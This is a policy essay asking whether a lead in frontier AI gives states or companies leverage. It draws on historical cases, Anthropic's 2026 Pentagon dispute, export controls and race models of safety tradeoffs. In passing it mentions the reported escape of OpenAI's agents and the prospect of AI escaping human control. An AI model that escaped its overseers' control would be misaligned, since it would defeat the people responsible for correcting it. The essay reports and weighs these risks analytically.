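Claude Mythos Preview gave the United States a capability that China lacked for about eight months, but Washington has won few concessions with it. The history of older technologies makes this less surprising. Other countries have sometimes used a new weapon better than the country that invented it, and weaker opponents have often refused the demands of countries with overwhelming arms.

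### Inventing a technology and adopting it

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it saw the carrier mainly as a base for the battleships' spotter planes. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in battleships, realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that attacks on its own. That idea transformed naval warfare, and the British lost their early lead.

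In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) uses this case to illustrate his adoption capacity theory. He argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change needed depends on how far an armed force has to rethink its main task and how much status its leading officers stand to lose. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich, established powers benefit. If it disrupts the organisation, even they may fail to adopt it, and the balance of power can shift.

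Carrier warfare required a great deal of both. The Soviet Union tried to adopt it for decades and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had been working on it for twenty years and was only starting to become competent. The United States succeeded, but Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes its carrier aviation as fragile and unsure of its doctrine until the navy learned from combat in the Second World War.

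Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to any weapon. In his theory, if armed forces can use much the same AI as businesses do, it should spread quickly, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and nobody will keep an advantage for long. If the useful military systems need secret research, or so much compute that few countries can afford them, the leaders will keep more of their advantage. There is evidence for both outcomes today. Any army can download a Chinese open-weight model, but most of the compute for training frontier models is in the United States.

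Horowitz also expected armed forces to adopt some uses of AI much more readily than others. Project Maven, an American programme that uses image recognition to analyse drone video, threatened nobody's status or way of fighting. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously, got no funding for production, which he blames on bureaucratic resistance.

One reply is that the leader in models can also lead in adoption. The Royal Navy's mistake was avoidable, and Anthropic already treats domestic adoption as one of four fronts on which the United States has to compete. That's fair, but it still implies that the best model isn't enough. A better reply is that it is easier to explain failures with theories of this kind than to predict them. Horowitz acknowledges this about arguments from organisational culture, since it is hard to know whether an organisation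 can adopt a technology until it has tried.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, studies general-purpose technologies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. These technologies, such as electricity and the computer, can improve work in almost every industry. Most of their benefit comes from ordinary firms putting them to use, which takes decades. Ding therefore expects the country where such a technology spreads most widely into everyday use to gain the most power, even if another country has the most advanced companies. This spread, or diffusion, depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, a broad supply of engineers who can fit the technology to each firm's needs.

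His example is Japan, which many people in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States. Japanese companies excelled at making electronics and memory chips. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, America brought computers into far more of its workforce and had many more software engineers and computer scientists to help. Japan did not overtake the United States. Computers were probably not the whole reason, because Japan also had a financial crash in the early 1990s and an ageing population.

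Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy, although it does poorly in current adoption surveys. But if he is right that the gains from AI take decades to arrive, a six-to-nine-month lead in model quality should make little difference to them. Delaying frontier models by a few months would then do little economic harm, as long as businesses kept adopting the models they already had.

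### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No lead in AI has come close to that monopoly, so the period is a useful test of how much a technological monopoly can achieve.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and roughly 50 in 1948. It stored them in parts, and only about 30 of its bombers could drop them. But the Soviet Union had none, and its cities were in ruins after the war with Germany. American officials hoped the bomb would help them in negotiations, and Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to make the Soviets easier to deal with at a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb, and the conference ended without agreement.

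| What Washington wanted from Moscow | What happened | Did the bomb help? |
|---|---|---|
| Free elections in Poland and elsewhere in Eastern Europe | Communists controlled the region by 1948 | No |
| Soviet troops out of northern Iran (1946) | They left in May 1946 | Disputed: President Truman later claimed to have sent an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and Iran had offered Moscow an oil deal |
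| International control of atomic energy on American terms (1946) | Moscow refused, and tested its own bomb in August 1949 | No |
| An end to the blockade of West Berlin (1948–49) | Stalin lifted it in May 1949 | Doubtful: an airlift had already kept the city supplied for almost a year |

The monopoly also encouraged the Soviet Union to catch up. Stalin put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing within weeks of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years, but with help from spies they took four.

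This case doesn't prove that a monopoly is useless, for two reasons. First, the bomb may have deterred some Soviet actions. Fear of it may be part of the reason Soviet forces never shot down the planes supplying Berlin, for example. Second, Washington made little attempt to use the bomb for coercion, so the case can't show that a determined threat would have failed. The B-29 bombers it sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. The case does show that a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world may still rarely be willing to threaten anyone with it.

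### Do threats from stronger states work?

Compellence means using threats to make another state change what it is doing, whereas deterrence means discouraging it from acting. A weapon may be very good for one and poor for the other. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) argues that advocates of nuclear superiority confuse the two and expect weapons built to prevent a catastrophe to extract political concessions as well.

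The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states with compellence, which means demanding a change in the status quo and threatening force if the demand is refused. They published their first results in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and a fuller account in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their later book. Their dataset contains 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

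| Who made the threat | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Nuclear-armed states threatening a state without nuclear weapons | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

Only ten of the threats succeeded for a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear-armed states still did worse after Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional military strength, the stakes and other factors, but the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. They also found no clear difference when they counted partial concessions as successes and allowed for limited use of force.

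They give three reasons why nuclear threats can fail. Most threats concern something the challenger wants to take or recover, and a nuclear weapon is more likely to destroy it. Using one would also bring sanctions and isolation, and would drive other states into opposing alliances. The challenger's own survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept those consequences. American threats did not get North Korea to release the crew of the USS Pueblo in 1968, or Iran to release the hostages at the American embassy in 1979, although letting them go would have done little harm to either country's security.

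Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a different conclusion in the same issue of the journal. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. He argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can push a little harder, so the other side backs down first. On Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, he defended his data as well tested and criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's research as careless.

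Kroenig's data came from the International Crisis Behavior project, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to free hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union complained. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's study and found that the link between nuclear superiority and winning disappeared when they made other reasonable choices about how to classify the cases and which statistical model to use.

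Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates also don't account for how much each state demands, and stronger states may demand more. Another post on Duck of Minerva illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a strong state demands 90% of whatever is in dispute, a weak state demands 30%, and each succeeds half the time. The strong state gets three times as much with the same success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply to a related objection, that nuclear powers make demands that are harder to win. They found that 51% of nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. But those percentages don't measure how much each state asked for.

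Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have overlooked how states enter crises. A government that knows it is outmatched usually avoids the crisis, so the states that do end up in one are evenly matched in strength and commitment, and weapons can't predict which will win. Weapons should matter when a threat comes as a surprise, because the target has had no chance to stay out. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30% and argued that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help in these cases.

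A sudden jump in AI capability could catch a rival in the middle of a dispute that it entered on different assumptions. But to threaten the rival with the new capability, the leader would have to reveal it. If the threat is a cyber attack, revealing too much would let the target find and fix the flaw that the attack relies on.

Some of the reasons why nuclear threats fail don't apply to AI. A state can use hacking tools or better drones on a small scale, without destroying a city, so a threat to use them is easier to believe. Drones can also help to take territory, which nuclear weapons can't do. In these ways AI looks more like conventional military power. But conventional power often fails to compel too. In 1990 the United States threatened Iraq with vastly superior forces, and Iraq still refused to leave Kuwait. The United States and its allies had to fight a war to drive it out.

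### What a "wonder weapon" would leave unsolved

If threats fail, the country leading in AI might hope that AI will make wars easy to win. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) argues that even artificial general intelligence would leave armed forces with many of their present problems. He first considers whether it would improve their decisions, then whether it would speed them up.

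A superior mind can still lose to an opponent who behaves unpredictably. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble, though it looks like a triumph of strategy. If French and British commanders had understood sooner where the main attack was coming from, they could have cut off the German army. An AI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Current models also make strange mistakes, and an enemy would look for them. Even if an AI found the attack route with the fewest losses, the attacker would still lose heavily against well-prepared defenders who have dispersed and taken cover.

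People usually associate speed with a "wonder weapon", such as a drone swarm that overwhelms every defence or sensors that make the whole battlefield visible. Weisiger accepts that such weapons would bring advantages. But in Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to countermeasures, from targeted jamming to simple nets. The enemy targets the most effective systems first, so an army that relies on them has to keep replacing them and can fight only as well as its factories allow.

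Even a complete military victory may not produce the political result the winner wanted, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this, because no message, however well written, persuades people to act against their core interests. If people suspected that a foreign AI was producing the messages, they might resist the occupation even harder.

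Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a weak country's nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With them, North Korea has kept its arsenal despite America's much larger one. Fearon compares old wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

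Fearon and Weisiger both think AI could still bring ordinary military advantages. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to help with similar seizures of territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Weisiger expects the gap between armies that use AI and those that don't to widen. But he thinks much of the benefit of speed will come well before artificial general intelligence, so an advanced army with slightly less capable AI might fight nearly as well.

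Weisiger's argument is weakest where it relies on past wars between human planners. He recognises that nobody can say in advance what a wonder weapon would be. If AI produced several new weapons at once, the other side might not have time to invent a countermeasure for each. Producing several at once would require much faster progress in manufacturing as well as in research.

### Factories, energy and allies

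Amodei has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily, and he gives AI-driven drones as an example. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that a better benchmark score doesn't produce drones, which also requires finding minerals, building factories, supplying electricity, training engineers and getting the drones to the war. He wants anyone who warns of a lead to say which capability they mean, whether it works outside tests, and whether the lead will last beyond the next model release.

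China is stronger by most of these measures than it is in AI models. It produces nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing output and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and guided weapons. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on exporting them, and the United States threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

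Both sides gave something up, but this is still a clearer case of a government changing its policy under pressure than anything that followed the release of Mythos. Some of that pressure came from China, the country that was behind in AI.

The United States has strengths outside AI, above all its allies. Its lead in compute depends on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands. Cutting allies off from the best models could harm the United States, partly because it could put this cooperation at risk.

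People who expect a decisive AI lead answer that AI will eventually improve all the other inputs. Models could design better factories, find substitutes for scarce metals and plan supply lines. This may well happen, but it would take years and would also help China, which has more factories to improve. Bauschard also notes that Amodei expects AI powerful enough to escape human control, yet when he writes about China he assumes that governments will keep control of it. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories and allies unimportant, it is less certain that the country that built it will still control it.

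### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The best reply to Horowitz and Ding is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can do some of the work of adopting it. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a capable model can write the software that connects it to an old database, test the result and teach the staff how to use it. It could also substitute for the engineers whose scarcity, in Ding's theory, slows diffusion, and the country with the most compute could run the most copies of it.

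If this is right, a lead in models becomes more valuable even if AI speeds up adoption equally everywhere. Suppose the leader has a new model seven months before its rival but needs 36 months to put it into military use, while the rival needs only 24. The rival finishes after 31 months, five months before the leader. If AI cuts both adoption times by two-thirds, the leader finishes after 12 months and the rival after 15. Faster adoption therefore gives the side with the better model more of a chance against a better-organised rival.

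Fearon gives reasons to doubt that adoption will speed up that much. Even if an AI invents a brilliant way to use drone swarms, people still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production and military use. Those people want different things and keep useful information to themselves. An air force, for example, may resist giving up its pilots. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends mainly on its government and society.

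Experience in 2025 and 2026 supports Fearon more than Anthropic's expectation that governments can field improvements within weeks. According to The Cipher Brief, armed forces still take years to turn AI into a real battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months has almost no military value. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but according to The Cipher Brief, the budget did not reflect that urgency.

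Many of the obstacles are practical. Most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Under its Pentagon contract, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or equipment in the field. In March the US Army announced Project ARIA to develop AI that works with poor or no communications, but the project was still at an early stage when The Cipher Brief reported on it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that most programmes stall after the prototype stage, before producing a system that troops can trust. They need clean data, clear lines of authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI.

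Politics caused delays too. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Within a year, their dispute over the company's limits on military use had gone to court.

Where adoption succeeded, it followed the pattern Horowitz described in 2018. American forces were already using AI for intelligence and planning, largely through Palantir's software, and this work changes little about who fights or how. Front-line units adopted AI more slowly. The evidence from China is also mixed. The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing is deploying autonomous drones quickly and can draw on civilian AI companies more easily than Washington can, but one of the documented military uses of DeepSeek is in healthcare.

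Ukraine has no frontier AI developer, but it has moved fastest in some of the areas where the United States has struggled. It has built AI into drone operations and adapts them during battle, and Carlos Perez of TrustedSec says American forces are still learning from it. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so its experience gives some support to the idea that AI can supply missing labour. It adopted AI quickly because it was fighting for survival and could see each day what worked.

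## Does leading in AI give a company or a movement political influence?

The American armed forces get their frontier models from private companies, so a lead in AI might give political influence to those companies rather than to the state. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal gives two reasons to expect this. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The leading developers also understand their models better than the officials who might regulate them. Segal argues that the Communist Party clearly controls China's technology companies, but that the United States has not settled whether the companies or the state should govern AI.

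### The "race to the top"

Part of the AI safety movement (the researchers, donors and campaigners who worry about losing control of AI) has bet on this kind of influence, mainly through Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls the strategy a "race to the top" on safety. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* explains the reasoning that if careful companies stay away from the frontier, careless ones will define it. On this view, a careful company with one of the best models can hire the best alignment researchers, publish its safety practices and speak to governments with some authority. Rivals see that the practices work and copy them, so they spread through the whole industry.

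Critics object that such a company speeds up the race it wants to reform, because each of its strong models gives competitors a reason to hurry. Staying at the frontier also takes billions of dollars, so the company needs investors who expect growth, and eventually it has to keep up with competitors. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by late September, a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, but that duty doesn't determine which takes priority.

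The best evidence for the bet comes from safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months. In 2025, with Anthropic's support, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such policies and report serious incidents. Rivals did copy Anthropic, but the British government was also asking companies for this kind of policy in 2023, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. Publishing a policy is also easy. The bet faced a harder test in 2026, when Anthropic had to defend a position that its own government disliked.

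### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. After months of negotiation, Hegseth directed the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

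Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained why he wouldn't agree. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable for use in weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

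The Pentagon worried about relying on a supplier that could change its product. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the matter, pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's weights and safeguards. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports connected the episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but Michael said the episode made him doubt that the software would keep working.

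On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. The Pentagon threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused on 26 February, noting that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

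Anthropic was in an unusually strong position for a supplier. Segal reports that American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran when the Pentagon imposed the label. Anthropic still couldn't get the Pentagon to accept either exception, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. MeriTalk reports that by June it had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. A company's bargaining power over its own government depends on its lead over domestic rivals, and Anthropic's lead was small. Its capability did keep officials interested, and they continued to discuss using Mythos for sensitive work while arguing in court that Anthropic was a danger.

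Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts split over them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael insisted a week later that the company was still a designated risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but ruled that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to make it fail, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the next supplier would face the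 same choice between giving in and becoming an official threat to national security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would. Until then, the second label stands. Anthropic's one clear victory rested mainly on constitutional protection for free speech, which would have applied equally to a company with a mediocre model.

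### The export controls of June 2026

The June order restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also hurt Anthropic at home. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also long held that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The order nevertheless covered remote use, even by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

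*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made three promises to get the controls lifted: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for its future models, and to report malicious activity. OpenAI, which had cooperated with the Pentagon, also had to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, so the order against Anthropic can't have been only a punishment for its dispute with the Pentagon. Both companies came under closer government control because they had very capable models.

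On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. This was a partial success for the safety movement, many of whose members had long wanted governments to examine powerful models before release. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public probably helped bring the order about. A warning about a dangerous model is more convincing from a company that has built one and is giving up sales by not releasing it. But once officials took the warning seriously, Anthropic had little say in how they responded. By the end of November, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei was asking Congress for a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary" and "secretive" decisions about models.

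### The White House Accord

Amodei called for slower development in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The one-page Accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that a company can break it without legal penalty.

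Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Amodei had some influence on the Accord's terms. He had proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, although auditing is common enough in other industries that someone else might have suggested it. The Accord does nothing to slow development, which was his main request. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", which is close to what the White House had wanted all along. Amodei signed but called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

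Public alarm seems to have done more than Anthropic's good example to get the companies to the White House. The Accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, including the escape of OpenAI's agents. Alarm creates pressure to act, but the administration and the companies could still choose a mild response. Half of the signatories were also included without a lead in frontier models. Meta and xAI were behind the leaders, and Nvidia is there because it makes the chips.

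### The camp that favours speed

Several of the most influential opponents of a slowdown have never built a frontier model. Sacks advises the president. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sat beside Trump at the signing and has argued with Amodei all year about chip sales to China and open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, invests in AI companies and funds political campaigns. Their influence comes from access, money and the economy's growing dependence on AI investment.

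The speed camp has done better with the president than with legislators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curtail those laws anyway, but Parekh reports that both Republican and Democratic states kept passing them. The speed camp also has an easier task in Washington because it mostly wants the federal government to hold back, which a friendly president can arrange alone. A legal limit on AI development has to get through Congress and then past the president.

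### Money and voters in the 2026 elections

The groups favouring speed started the 2026 campaign with much more money. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among its main donors. Meta planned to spend about $65 million, mostly on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards. These sums mix money raised with money planned and don't include later donations, so they indicate only the imbalance at the start.

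In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

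Leading the Future was trying to elect friendly legislators from both parties, so neither the local votes on buildings nor the Democratic victory shows whether its money was wasted. A better test will come in 2027, when Senate Democrats plan to introduce a comprehensive AI bill and the new Congress may have to decide whether federal law should override state laws.

The ballot results were not a victory for the safety movement either. Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and voters who share those complaints haven't asked for slower frontier models. Fewer data centres could still slow AI development by limiting compute. Anthropic can't easily oppose data centres, because it needs them as much as its competitors do. A campaign group that trains no models is freer to side with the voters, but it lacks Anthropic's technical authority.

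### Should company leaders set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes about the dangers, but does not want him to set the rules. Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, Karpf argues, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Its commercial ambitions come first, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". (Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale, saying the company first had to be able to make confident decisions about safety, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.)

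Karpf's best example is the plan for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine a bank that misbehaves. Evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill have no such power. They would also work beside people with the same skills who earn several times as much, so many would end up applying for jobs at the company. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

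Amodei has since partly answered this objection. On 30 November he proposed laws that would let a government agency stop a company from training a model, and he said that obeying them should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. The same day, Brockman, who had helped fund Leading the Future, joined Altman in calling for shared limits on AI capability, but they did not ask the government to enforce them.

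A harsher charge against leaders like Amodei is that they frighten the public to encourage heavy regulation, which would protect their market position by keeping smaller competitors out. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects this charge and thinks Amodei feels obliged to describe what he expects to happen. This is a judgement of Amodei's character, which readers who distrust him have no reason to share.

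The business Anthropic has given up is better evidence. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company puts its lost business from the supply-chain label at billions of dollars. A company that cared only about its market position would probably have given the Pentagon what it wanted, as OpenAI's quick deal suggests. Anthropic also says it gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence, because some of those firms might have used Claude to build competing models.

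Sincere people can still propose rules that help their own company. If the law required every developer to do the testing Anthropic already does, its rivals would bear most of the new cost. Anthropic could also gain from a rule against training models beyond a certain level of capability, if its safeguards were the best. That rule looks less self-serving because it would restrict the leading company first, but Amodei wants companies with good enough safeguards to be able to continue. A race to the top is meant to reward the safest company, so the rule isn't bad just because Anthropic would benefit. It matters more who judges the safeguards. An independent agency could rule against Anthropic, whereas under the White House Accord each company hires its own auditor.

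## Why does competition push developers to take more risk?

A company that takes safety seriously still has to decide how much speed to give up for it, and its decision depends on how close its rivals are. In a race, each developer chooses how fast and how safely to work partly out of fear that another will finish first. A simple model is enough to show how developers who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

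### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

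Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins without causing a disaster, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds the rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *d*, and the follower's enmity *e*. The follower starts *d* behind, so to win it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*. That is also its chance of success, so undercutting the leader is worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader's AI works times what that success is worth to the follower. It therefore gains by undercutting if

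*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is at most its lead divided by enmity. Above that level, the follower cuts its own precautions and overtakes. Going lower would only make the leader's AI more dangerous, since it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, capped at 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe and still win.

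With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.4, it can afford 0.5. The follower's expected payoffs in that second case are:

| Leader's safety | Follower undercuts | Follower holds back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Undercut |

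Both teams would prefer a completely safe leader, because the leader would then get 1 instead of 0.5 and the follower 0.6 instead of 0.3. But if the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level of just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.6. The leader knows this, so it cuts its own precautions first.

A lead of 0.2 means that the follower could catch up by giving up a fifth of full safety. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, but if they took a developer twelve months, a lead of 0.2 would be about ten weeks. The American lead over China of six to nine months would be 0.5 to 0.75, which allows fairly high safety even at full enmity. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI in cyber attacks lasted only weeks. On these assumptions, the rivalry between American companies leaves less room for safety than the rivalry with China, unless enmity between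 the companies is much lower.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can be high either because the rivals are hostile or because losing would be very harmful. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter rivals wouldn't take many risks to build a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

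Beliefs about what an AI lead would bring can be dangerous even if they are wrong. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will accept much more risk than one that expects the winner to get slightly better terms in trade talks.

### More rivals

With several teams, the leader has to worry about whichever team is second. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. When the range is wide, capability matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

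| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, extra teams raise the risk because they tend to shrink the gap between first and second place. When no team's capability is known, extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins.

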